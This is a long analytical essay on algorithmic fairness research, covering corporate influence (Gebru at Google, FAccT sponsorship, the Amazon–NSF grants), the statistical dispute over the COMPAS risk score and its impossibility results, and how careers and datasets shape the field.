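Managers have much more power over their employees than over professors who receive a company grant. In 2020 Gebru, four Google colleagues and several outside researchers wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. It covered the energy the models use and the prejudices they learn from their training text. The group submitted it to FAccT, and Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

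Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if the managers refused her conditions. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in her research division and their allies. She criticized how managers had handled the paper and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. On 2 December a manager replied that Google could not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation. The manager ended her employment immediately and described her mailing-list message as inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru published parts of the reply and said that Google had fired her.

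Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in an email that Gebru had resigned. He wrote that the company required two weeks for internal review, but her group had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline. He also wrote that the paper ignored recent research on making language models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered earlier research. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

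The two sides disagree about whether Gebru resigned. They agree that managers told employees to withdraw a paper critical of a technology the company was developing and refused to identify the reviewers. Dean's objections may have been reasonable comments on a draft, but FAccT had its own reviewers to judge the paper, and they accepted it. Young and colleagues call Google's conduct an attempt at censorship. Leaked documents that Reuters reported on the same month partly support them. Google had told researchers to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing about certain subjects, and in some cases had told them to "strike a positive tone".

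Gebru's dismissal is stronger evidence than any count of grants, because it shows a company trying to stop a particular paper. It also shows that a company's control is limited, since the paper had authors outside Google, came out anyway, and got far more attention than it would have otherwise. Nobody can count the papers that employees decided not to write afterwards. One respondent to the survey by Laufer and colleagues wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

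Companies can also close a team. Twitter cut most of its ethics researchers in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, although it kept other groups that work on responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to products. Some of this work has continued. Microsoft supported FAccT in 2024, and its fairness group in Montreal was advertising internships in December 2025, according to a post carried by Lightnews. The advertisement is evidence that the group still exists, but not of its size or its power to delay a product. Even if Meta loses interest in fairness, it has a reason to keep MCGrad, because the technique improves its predictions.

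### FAccT's sponsors

FAccT dropped Google as a supporter in 2021 while its committee revised the sponsorship rules. Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* points out that the conference still took money that year from DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. In 2022, FAccT's steering committee voted against both Google and Meta as sponsors, and DeepMind gave $75,000.

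*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), which the conference commissioned, reports that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, nearly half of what the conference spent. Companies provided 71% of the sponsorship money and foundations the rest. Two of the six members of the executive committee, and 18 of the 72 members of the steering committee, had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Barocas himself works for Microsoft Research.

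The conference could not easily have done without company money. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs at $386,500, although the items they list, such as the venue and streaming, add up to $336,500. Registration fees and foundation grants came to $292,000, which is less than either figure and leaves nothing for the $190,000 spent on travel support and accessibility. A one-time gift of $223,000 from the ACM, FAccT's parent body, covered part of the gap.

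Barocas and Hildebrandt describe corporate sponsorship as a kind of tax on the companies that may contribute most to the problems under discussion. They also doubt that foundation money is much purer, because many foundations depend on fortunes made in the same industry. Luminate, the largest foundation sponsor in 2022, distributes money from eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Foundation money spent on an academic conference is also unavailable to civil rights groups.

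As of August 2026, the conference's rules bar sponsors from any say over papers, speakers, prizes or committees. Sponsors pay into a general fund and cannot choose how the conference spends it. The procedure for approving sponsors still favours acceptance. The steering committee votes on a sponsor only if at least two members object, and it normally rejects the sponsor only if at least half the committee votes and a majority of those votes are against it.

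These rules protect the choice of papers reasonably well. They do less to stop a conference from lending its sponsors respectability and giving them an advantage in recruiting, two other risks that Barocas and Hildebrandt identify. A sponsor that pays $75,000 under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gets thanks from the stage, a logo in the venue, eight free places, and the contact details of every attendee who agrees to share them. Under the same policy, FAccT does not support sponsors' recruitment events.

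### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019 Amazon and the NSF each promised $10 million over three years for university research on fairness in AI. GovTech's *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows* quotes Sarah T. Roberts of UCLA, who asked whether there were "a lot of foxes guarding the hen house". Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington worried that researchers who wanted to avoid Amazon's money would have to pass up a rare federal programme in their field. His colleague Bill Howe welcomed the programme as the first of its kind and "really quite huge".

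Under the terms of the last call for proposals, in 2021, Amazon was kept out of the selection. NSF ran the reviews without Amazon present and gave it only summary numbers about the applications. Researchers had to publish their results promptly. But each winning team also signed a separate agreement with Amazon, which could ask for reports, calls and site visits, though researchers were not to tell it anything they didn't plan to make public. Amazon also received a free licence to any inventions. Teams had to release their software under licences that let companies build it into closed products, and could not normally use licences that require companies to share their changes.

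The critics' best evidence is the programme's description, in which NSF wrote that funded projects "will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". Someone who thinks police should not use face recognition at all would not share that goal. The lead researcher also had to be an expert in computer science. Yet the 2021 call acknowledged that the choice of a fairness metric "goes beyond the technology domain" and should involve policy makers and the justice system. It also invited proofs that fairness criteria conflict.

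The final 13 awards, worth up to $9.5 million, went mostly to technical projects. The NSF lists work on fair auctions, speech recognition for more kinds of speakers, and the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One project studied risk scores in juvenile courts, and its title refers to making them more equitable and transparent. No title mentions restricting or withdrawing a system. Titles are limited evidence, however, and a computer science programme would probably have chosen technical projects without Amazon's involvement. By June 2026 the NSF had archived the programme, having issued no new call in the series since 2021.

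### Does the money change the findings?

Medicine has the kind of evidence needed to support the charge of capture. Young and colleagues cite a review by Sergio Sismondo, which found that drug trials with company sponsors are more likely to publish results that favour the sponsor, even when their methods are rigorous. Companies can achieve this by publishing selectively and interpreting the results generously. Neither Young and colleagues nor Abdalla and Abdalla compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded fairness researchers. They document researchers' ties to companies and infer the influence from what happened in other fields.

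Some well-known work is evidence against this view. Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published a 2018 study that exposed high error rates in Microsoft's own face analysis. danah boyd of Microsoft Research co-wrote the paper on the five traps, which warns that the best remedy may involve no technology, and Hanna Wallach, also of Microsoft, co-wrote *Measurement and Fairness*. In 2021 Twitter's researchers found that its photo-cropping program slightly favoured white people over Black people. They concluded that fairness metrics alone could not settle the matter and recommended giving users control over how their pictures appeared. Twitter largely stopped using the program.

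A defender of the capture theory can answer that these criticisms did the companies little harm. Twitter did not earn its money by cropping photographs, and Microsoft loses nothing when its employees criticize the methods of an academic field. Google objected to a paper about language models, which mattered much more to its business. That would explain why companies tolerate some critics and not others, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can dismiss any published criticism as harmless. To make it testable, they would need to say in advance which products are too valuable for a company's researchers to criticize.

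A comparison of company-funded papers with other papers would also have to account for how companies choose whom to fund. If 60% of company-funded papers recommend adjusting an algorithm and only 40% of other papers do, the money may have changed the authors' minds, or the companies may have picked authors who already thought that way. Researchers could test these explanations by checking what the same authors recommended before they had the grant. If the NSF released its review scores, researchers could also compare the later work of applicants who narrowly won and narrowly missed an award from the NSF and Amazon.

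FAccT has begun to collect some of the information such a study would need. It says it uses a detailed disclosure form to ask authors what part each funder played in designing their study, interpreting the data, approving the manuscript and deciding to submit it. The form was optional when the conference introduced it in 2022.

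## Can evidence decide which fairness criterion is right?

In 2016 two groups analysed the same Florida court records and disagreed about whether a risk score called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS, which Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to American courts, rates people from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Because the records are public, later researchers could check most of what each group claimed.

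### Two verdicts on COMPAS

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica journalists requested the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They matched these people to later arrests by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and similar violations. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the journalists treated both medium and high scores as signs that a defendant might reoffend.

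| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Miss rate (reoffenders not flagged) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Predictive value (flags that were right) | 63% | 59% |

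ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as white ones to be flagged. Northpointe answered that its flags were right about equally often in both groups. A judge who sees a flag doesn't know what the defendant will do, and can only ask how reliable such flags are. ProPublica stood by its findings, replying that the errors still fell much more heavily on Black defendants. It admitted in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that four of the 10,985 cases in one analysis had overlapping dates, but excluding them did not change the result.

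The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also attacked the article in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They feared that a mistaken charge of bias would discourage policymakers from using a tool that could help reduce the prison population. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which had developed its own risk score.

Some of their criticisms were sound. ProPublica had treated a result with a 5.8% chance of arising by luck as evidence of a racial difference, although it fell short of the usual standard even in a sample of more than 10,000. Northpointe had designed the recidivism scores for people under supervision after a conviction, not for people awaiting trial. That criticism also applies to Broward County, which used the scores for people awaiting trial.

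Flores and colleagues also objected to combining medium and high scores into one flag, but this criticism backfired. When they counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, though the ratio between them rose from about two to almost three.

Their main argument was that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Under professional standards for educational and psychological testing, an assessment is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, which is close to Cleary's 1966 definition. By that standard they found no bias. In both groups, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time. Knowing a defendant's race as well as the score did not significantly improve the prediction.

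### A mistake that both sides missed

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in ProPublica's data by plotting defendants according to assessment date. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so the journalists could not follow anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. They dropped those people if they had no new arrest, but kept the 998 who had one. This raised the reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Northpointe had used the same files without noticing the error, as had Flores and colleagues and many researchers who tested new methods on them.

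ProPublica's central finding still held despite the mistake. The mistake could not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend. It hardly changed the miss rates, because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others.

The correction weakened Northpointe's defence more. Predictive value fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so the gap grew from about four percentage points to six. The six-point gap is statistically significant by the usual test. It also runs in the opposite direction from ProPublica's complaint, since flags on white defendants were wrong more often.

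The records show a clearer fault in the score that got less attention. ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. By Northpointe's own standard, the score overstated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the numbers cannot all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a simple equation connects ProPublica's finding to Northpointe's. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its predictive value, FNR its miss rate and FPR its false positive rate. In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These are the correct flags. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so multiplying by that ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the result by the (1 − p)N people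 who will not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same predictive value and miss rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of the people flagged reoffend, and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
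|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All flags, if 70% are right | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |

A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. The tool could flag fewer people in group 1. To lower that group's false positive rate to 13% while keeping 70% of its flags right, the tool could make only about 64 wrong flags and 150 correct ones, so it would miss 70% of the group's reoffenders. Alternatively, the tool could flag more people in group 2, until it has flagged 210 of the 700 who do not reoffend. It would still catch 210 reoffenders, but only half its flags in that group would be right.

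The equation also shows how much of the gap in Broward County to expect from the base rates alone. Suppose COMPAS had performed at roughly its overall rates in both groups, with 61% of its flags correct and 37% of reoffenders missed. The false positive rates would still have been about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone who is flagged a longer penalty than everyone who isn't. If the penalty is 12 months longer, Black defendants in Broward County who never reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who never reoffend (12 months times the gap of 21.4 percentage points). Some probation services instead use risk scores to decide who gets extra help. A flag is then a benefit, and white reoffenders have the stronger complaint because they are flagged less often than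 Black reoffenders.

Courts often see a score instead of a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 40% of the people with a score of 0.4 reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
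- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No method can satisfy all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. This is because calibrated scores in a group must add up to the number of reoffenders, which in the example above is 500 in group 1 and 300 in group 2. Suppose the average score in both groups is 0.3 for people who don't reoffend and 0.7 for those who do. In group 1 the scores add up to 500 × 0.3 + 500 × 0.7 = 500, as they should. In group 2 they add up to 700 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.7 = 420, which is 120 too many.

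Other averages don't help. If x is the average score of people who do not reoffend and y is the average for reoffenders, calibration requires (1 − p)x + py = p, or

x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

The same x and y can satisfy this for two different base rates only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, although that score would be useless for telling people apart.

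The theorem also has an approximate version, in which a method that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. Small differences in base rates therefore cause only small conflicts. If the base rates in the earlier example were 32% and 30%, the false positive rates would be about 14% and 13%. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a computer's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan did not recommend which condition to give up.

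### The case for one cutoff

If one of the conflicting criteria has nothing to do with fairness, violating it is no loss. Corbett-Davies and Goel take this view of equal error rates in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), and argue that courts should treat people with the same risk the same way.

They begin with costs and benefits. If jailing a defendant costs society c and preventing a crime is worth b, jailing someone with a risk r of committing a crime is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, so the cutoff for r is c/b. A society willing to jail four people to prevent one violent crime should use a cutoff of 25%. Race matters in this calculation only where it helps to estimate someone's risk accurately.

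Such a rule usually produces unequal error rates, even though it treats everyone with the same risk identically. Imagine two groups of 200 defendants, where each defendant has either a 10% or a 40% risk of reoffending. The first group has 100 higher-risk defendants and the second has 50. Suppose the court jails everyone whose risk is above 25%. In the first group, it jails 60 of the 150 people who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it jails 30 of 165, a rate of 18%.

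Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated how a court with a 25% risk cutoff would have to change it to equalize false positive rates for violent crime in Broward County. The court would have to jail white defendants with a risk above 17%, but Black defendants only above 31%. (The paper attaches these figures to the wrong groups, as its own explanation shows.) The rule would be too strict for white defendants. Releasing higher-risk Black defendants would also increase crime in Black neighbourhoods, since most victims of violence know their attacker.

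False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose that 40 of 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend are in jail. Prosecutors then start charging Black people with minor drug offences, and the court releases 100 new defendants who pose little risk. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, although nobody has left jail and 100 more people face charges. Making predictions worse can have a similar effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised the false positive rates in the Broward data by degrading the scores for Black defendants until those scores were barely better than guesses.

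In Broward County, the predictions were slightly more accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants, so poor data did not explain the gap in error rates. This is a problem for the argument by Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates rewards decision-makers for collecting better data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration is enough either. A bank could score applicants only by postcode, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse reliable Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Ignoring a protected trait can also do harm. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that used the same cutoff for both would jail women who posed less risk than some of the men it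 released.

The case for a single cutoff depends on each kind of mistake being equally harmful whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this may be false, for example if jailing a Black defendant does more social damage. They also accept that arrests for minor crimes can overstate Black defendants' risk, because police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour. They therefore prefer to predict arrests for violence, which seem less affected. Some people also reject adding up harms and benefits when the harm is jailing someone who would have done nothing wrong. University of Toronto course notes state that a single cutoff is optimal within this framework, but that whether to adopt the framework is "exactly what's contested".

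In the 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extended the criticism to many more criteria. They found that imposing one of these criteria typically leads to a policy worse than some alternative on every aim the decision-maker has. In college admissions, for example, following popular criteria could produce a class less diverse and less well prepared than one the college could otherwise have admitted.

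### Philosophers on error rates

The philosopher Brian Hedden supported part of this argument in 2021 with a thought experiment. People in two rooms each hold a coin with a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. A forecaster reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. This seems perfectly fair, because the label contains everything there is to know about the toss.

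Suppose each room has 20 people, each with one coin. In room A, ten coins have a 90% chance of heads and ten have a 10% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. On average, ten coins land heads in each room. Of the ten that land tails, the forecaster wrongly predicts heads for one in room A and four in room B. Predictive value also differs, at 90% in room A and 60% in room B. Hedden concluded that a fair method can violate almost all the popular statistical criteria, and that only calibration within groups might be a requirement of fairness.

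The base rates in this example are equal, so the forecaster could satisfy all three of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's conditions by giving everyone a score of 50%. But that would mean ignoring the labels, which doesn't seem fairer.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Robert Long (2020) also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Long notes that people who describe a trade-off between that criterion and calibration assume both capture something important, and that philosophers had not examined this assumption.

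Unlike the coins in Hedden's example, defendants do not come with labels stating their true risk. A court gets an estimate from a company, based on arrest records that may be wrong in different ways for different groups. If the labels in one room were inaccurate, unequal error rates might be the first sign. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but they can still be a good reason to investigate.

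The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended such a role for error rates in 2020. Hellman argued that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a flagged person, while fairness concerns what the judge should do. Deciding what to do requires weighing the harm of jailing a harmless person against the harm of releasing a dangerous one. Hellman therefore compared the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and treated a difference between groups as a sign of possible unfairness rather than proof.

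By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS wrongly flagged 151 Black defendants for every 100 Black reoffenders it missed, compared with 76 white defendants for every 100 white reoffenders it missed. The score's users seem willing to accept about twice as many wrongful flags to avoid missing a Black reoffender as to avoid missing a white one.

But a single cutoff can produce the same pattern. In the example with two groups of 200, the court applies the same cutoff to everyone, yet for every reoffender it releases, it wrongly jails six people in the first group and only two in the second. Hellman's ratio therefore can't show whether a court cares less about one group's freedom or the groups differ in risk. An unequal ratio is still a useful reason to find out which explanation is right.

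*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) defends equal error rates with an argument that researchers could test. Employers mainly care about predictive value, the share of the people they hire who turn out to be good, while applicants care about their chance of getting the job if they are qualified. If qualified women expect to be rejected more often than qualified men, fewer of them may apply or train for the work. The base rate for women would then depend partly on the hiring tool. Evidence that applications or training respond in this way would strengthen the case for equal error rates in hiring. It would matter less for bail, since defendants don't choose to be in court.

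### Judging decisions by their effects on welfare

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most fairness criteria serve the interests of whoever makes the decision. In one hypothetical case, a company uses an algorithm to predict which employees will add most to profits, and promotes them. The company passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one will have children and the other will look after elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, because the choices maximize profit. In a second case, a university sets different cutoffs for predicted grades to admit more minority students, and an auditor calls this bias. Kasy thinks both conclusions show the problem with defining unfairness as a departure from the decision-maker's goal.

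Kasy proposes that researchers estimate how a decision changes people's lives, then add up the changes, giving more weight to people who are worse off. Suppose two employees, one earning $80,000 and the other $30,000, want a promotion that pays $10,000 more, and promoting the richer one would bring the firm $1,000 more profit. The richer employee should get the promotion if a dollar counts equally for everyone, but the poorer one should get it if a dollar for them counts for more than $1.10 for the richer employee or the firm.

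This approach captures effects that no error rate can measure, but it still requires a value judgement, because somebody has to choose the weights and decide whose welfare to include. In a bail decision, that means weighing harm to possible victims against harm to defendants and their families. The approach also needs evidence about what would have happened under a different decision, which an ordinary audit doesn't provide.

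Kasy's criticism fits some criteria better than others. Predictive parity can suit an employer, but a rule such as equal opportunity can cost a lender money, as it did in the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used. Kasy replies that fairness criteria and profit no longer conflict when profits are at their maximum, but real lenders with imperfect predictions cannot count on reaching that maximum.

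### What people call fair

If the choice depends on values, surveys might at least show which values people hold. In 2019 Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause found that demographic parity came closest to participants' judgements for both criminal risk scores and skin cancer predictions. In 2020 Galen Harrison and colleagues asked 502 online workers to compare models for bail decisions. More of them wanted equal false positive rates than equal accuracy, but on every trade-off the study tested, a substantial minority strongly preferred the less popular option.

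People's answers also depend on why they think a gap exists. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a hypothetical program that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each of the 28 questions gave different information about how accurate a model was when trained on one race alone, and how much training data each race had. Participants rated the fairness of three final models from 1 to 7. In one question, the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, and the final models were 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% and 78%.

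Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to judge a final model fairer if it kept the difference. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that people accept gaps they consider legitimate. They are less clear about the effect of unequal training data. In their summary, they write that participants were especially willing to keep differences that matched an imbalance in the data, but in their introduction, they write that participants were less accepting of differences they blamed on imbalanced data collection.

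The result is odd because a program that is 88% accurate for both races is better for Race B than one that is 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and it is no worse for Race A. Some participants may have rated the equal option lower because they doubted it was achievable. The participants also came from university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so they are a poor guide to public opinion. In addition, nobody in the scenario risked jail.

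Even in a larger and more representative survey, a majority's preference for a criterion that harmed a minority would not justify using it. Surveys are more useful for finding out whether people who disagree about a criterion disagree about values or only about what caused the gap. If they disagree only about the cause, evidence about it could change their minds.

### Data, proof and choice

Researchers have answered many of the questions in the COMPAS dispute, but by different means.

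| Question | Decided by | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did false positive rates differ by race in Broward County? | Data | Yes, and correcting the files did not change them |
| Were flags equally reliable for both races? | Data | Nearly, with a gap of about six points after the correction |
| Did the score exaggerate women's risk? | Data | Yes |
| Could a better formula have equalized every measure? | Proof | Only with perfect prediction or equal base rates |
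| Does one cutoff give the greatest total benefit? | Proof, given assumptions about costs | Yes, if the risk estimates are accurate and each mistake costs the same for everyone |
| How many people may a court jail to prevent one crime? | Choice | No agreed answer |
| Should past discrimination change how a court weighs its mistakes? | Choice | No agreed answer |

Some empirical questions still lack good answers. For example, researchers don't know exactly how far arrests in Broward County differed from actual crimes. Both sides relied on arrest data, so this uncertainty affects the false positive rates as well as the predictive values.

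Evidence can make some choices of criterion harder to defend than others. Someone who supports equal false positive rates because they think the gap in those rates comes from poor predictions for Black defendants is mistaken, since the predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Someone who supports them because wrongful detention does more damage in Black neighbourhoods is making a claim that researchers could investigate. And someone who defends COMPAS because a score should mean the same thing for everybody has to object to how Broward County used it on women.

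The number of people a court may jail to prevent one crime affects the dispute more than the choice of formula. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain. A court that accepted this would jail nobody on the basis of a risk score, so its false positive rate would be zero for every group.

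## Do careers and funding decide which problems are studied?

Many of the computer scientists who used ProPublica's COMPAS files needed records on which to test a new method and had no particular interest in bail. The files were free, recorded race and had just been in the news. By 2019 they were perhaps the most widely used data in the field, according to Barenstein. Researchers can make such a choice without a political aim or a company's money. Academics need publications to get jobs, grants to pay their staff and data to work on, and these needs can draw a field towards the same few problems. They can also affect the answers if the convenient data are misleading.

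### Ten computer scientists on their own work

In 2022 Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists who work on fairness in six European countries. Those who began early remembered how hard it was to interest their colleagues, who before about 2015 cared more about making programs run faster and handle more data. One researcher in Germany recalled searching the web for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair. A Dutch professor described years of trying to convince other computer scientists that the subject mattered.

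Early fairness work later brought its contributors recognition. By the time the interviews came out, one early contributor's first fairness paper had more than 1,000 citations, and a paper by another had more than 4,000. Career advantage can't easily explain why these people started working on fairness, but it could explain why others followed. The Dutch professor complained that once a topic becomes fashionable, it attracts many people who "aim to publish rather than to do something useful".

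Grants mattered to the interviewees as much as citations did. A professor in Germany, whose fairness projects also provided secure jobs, said, "The projects are just a funding tool." A British professor valued such projects partly because they paid for his students' future posts. Another professor in Germany described planning research around the people already employed. Fahimi and colleagues stress that the interviewees still cared about the work.

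Joan Fujimura's studies of cancer laboratories offer one way to explain how career and funding pressures affect research. In her account, research is "doable" when the experiment fits both the laboratory that has to carry it out and the wider world of colleagues, funders and partners who have to accept it. Suppose a computer science group wants to know whether a bank treats borrowers fairly. A doctoral student can download a credit dataset, train a model and submit the result to a familiar conference within months. Interviewing rejected borrowers would require the bank's cooperation, somebody trained in interviewing and a journal or conference whose reviewers value such work, all before a grant of three to five years runs out. The group may therefore choose the dataset even if it thinks the interviews are more important.

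The interviewees had made such compromises. One researcher tested a system on his colleagues because finding its intended users would have taken too long. The Dutch professor sent doctoral students to partner organizations for "short ethnographic studies", which lasted a few days and involved no formal training. A researcher in Greece could not think of a project that had got as far as involving the software's actual users.

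Partners such as banks and insurers supply data that universities can't get elsewhere, but they also limit what researchers do with it. One bank's budget didn't allow an Italian professor's team to build separate models to predict default within six months and within a year. The same professor said that companies became interested in fairness because of the law, as they had with privacy. The Dutch professor said an insurer wanted to be ready for future rules and even to "steer the discussion" about them.

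A Belgian professor, another early contributor, thought computer scientists should concentrate on the "distorted vision" in their data and ask computational and statistical questions, not "political ones". His view is close to the division of labour that the engineers defend, and it also suits a researcher whose colleagues reward statistical work. But statistical and political questions are hard to separate when accurate records describe unfair decisions, as with the retail chain's promotions.

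The interviews are good evidence of how funding and careers can affect research, but not of how often they do. Fahimi and colleagues approached 20 people, mostly through an EU-funded project in which they themselves took part, and ten gave interviews. The interviewees described choices they had made years earlier, and people tend to give neater reasons in hindsight.

### What drew each profession in

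People can object to a risk score or a hiring program for many reasons, including that it doesn't work, that its decisions can't be appealed, or that no one should be making those decisions at all. Narayanan asks why unequal treatment of groups became the main objection, and answers that this objection offered each profession something different.

Bias in automated decisions gave statisticians and computer scientists a clean mathematical problem that they could solve without studying the organization using the program. It gave legal scholars many open questions, because nobody knew exactly how established discrimination law applied to these decisions. A campaign to reform hiring in general would have given them less to do. Journalists got a story that readers understood immediately, which they rarely do with a story about a missing right of appeal. Journalists also had a new reason to report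 on old inequalities, because bias is easier to measure in one central program than in thousands of separate human decisions.

Narayanan describes the field as a coalition held together mainly by shared beliefs rather than material interests, and does not accuse anyone of careerism. Narayanan acknowledges that this is a generalization and offers no survey of why people joined. But the essay does identify a question that the focus on fairness left largely unexamined, which is whether hiring software predicts how well people do the job. Companies that sell this software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test the scores against job performance. When testers digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a video interview, one such program gave the candidate a much higher score. An audit that compares selection rates for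 men and women could easily miss this, because a bookshelf might help both equally.

### What the papers are about

Lenders and Oloo found that legal scholars and computer scientists write about fairness differently, as we would expect if each profession studies what suits its training. They searched for work on fairness in both disciplines, screened 6,027 results and kept 1,570. Legal scholars were much more likely to write about a particular area such as credit or employment, where they could ask whether existing laws were adequate. Computer scientists more often proposed general methods. Legal scholars were also vaguer about technology, and nearly all of them wrote about either classification (sorting people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse") or AI in general.

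The topics have also changed. The share of papers dealing with a specific field of application rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023, while the share on classification fell from about 64% in 2018 to 46% in 2023. Work on criminal risk scores increased after ProPublica's article, and work on hiring increased after the 2018 news that Amazon had scrapped its résumé program. The timing suggests that news coverage influences what researchers study, although both subjects might have grown anyway. *Algorithmic Fairness over the Years* (Oloo and Lenders, 2025) reports further results from the same 1,570 papers, so it does not extend the trend past 2023.

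Lenders and Oloo sorted the papers by title and abstract alone. They did not count a paper as about criminal justice if it only tested a general method on the COMPAS data. This rule was sensible because such a paper may contain nothing a judge could use.

Laufer and colleagues examined the 224 papers and abstracts that FAccT published from 2018 to 2021. They found that 69% dealt with fairness, compared with 26% each for accountability and transparency, although the conference is named after all three. A paper could count under several topics. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few addressed whether the procedure was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, with little on regulation. Legal, social and ethical work became more common over the four years.

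In their survey of members, which had few replies, respondents rated the development of new algorithms highly for intellectual merit but below three other topics for wider impact and priority for future work. A researcher who wants to impress colleagues might therefore choose a different project from one who wants to help defendants.

All these counts measure which topics researchers study. A field can study too few topics and still reach correct results about them, so other evidence is needed to show that convenience changed the results.

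### A handful of datasets

Of the FAccT papers, 75 used ready-made data. Fourteen of these (18.7%) used Adult Income, 13 (17.3%) used COMPAS and eight used German Credit. Only 23 of all the papers (10.3%) had original data about the world. The same three datasets recur in the wider literature. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) examined 558 fairness articles published between 2014 and June 2021 and identified 226 datasets. More than 100 of these appeared only once, while Adult appeared 118 times, COMPAS 81 and German Credit 35.

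Researchers can compare methods only if they test them on the same data, so shared datasets are useful. But a flaw in a shared dataset affects everyone who uses it.

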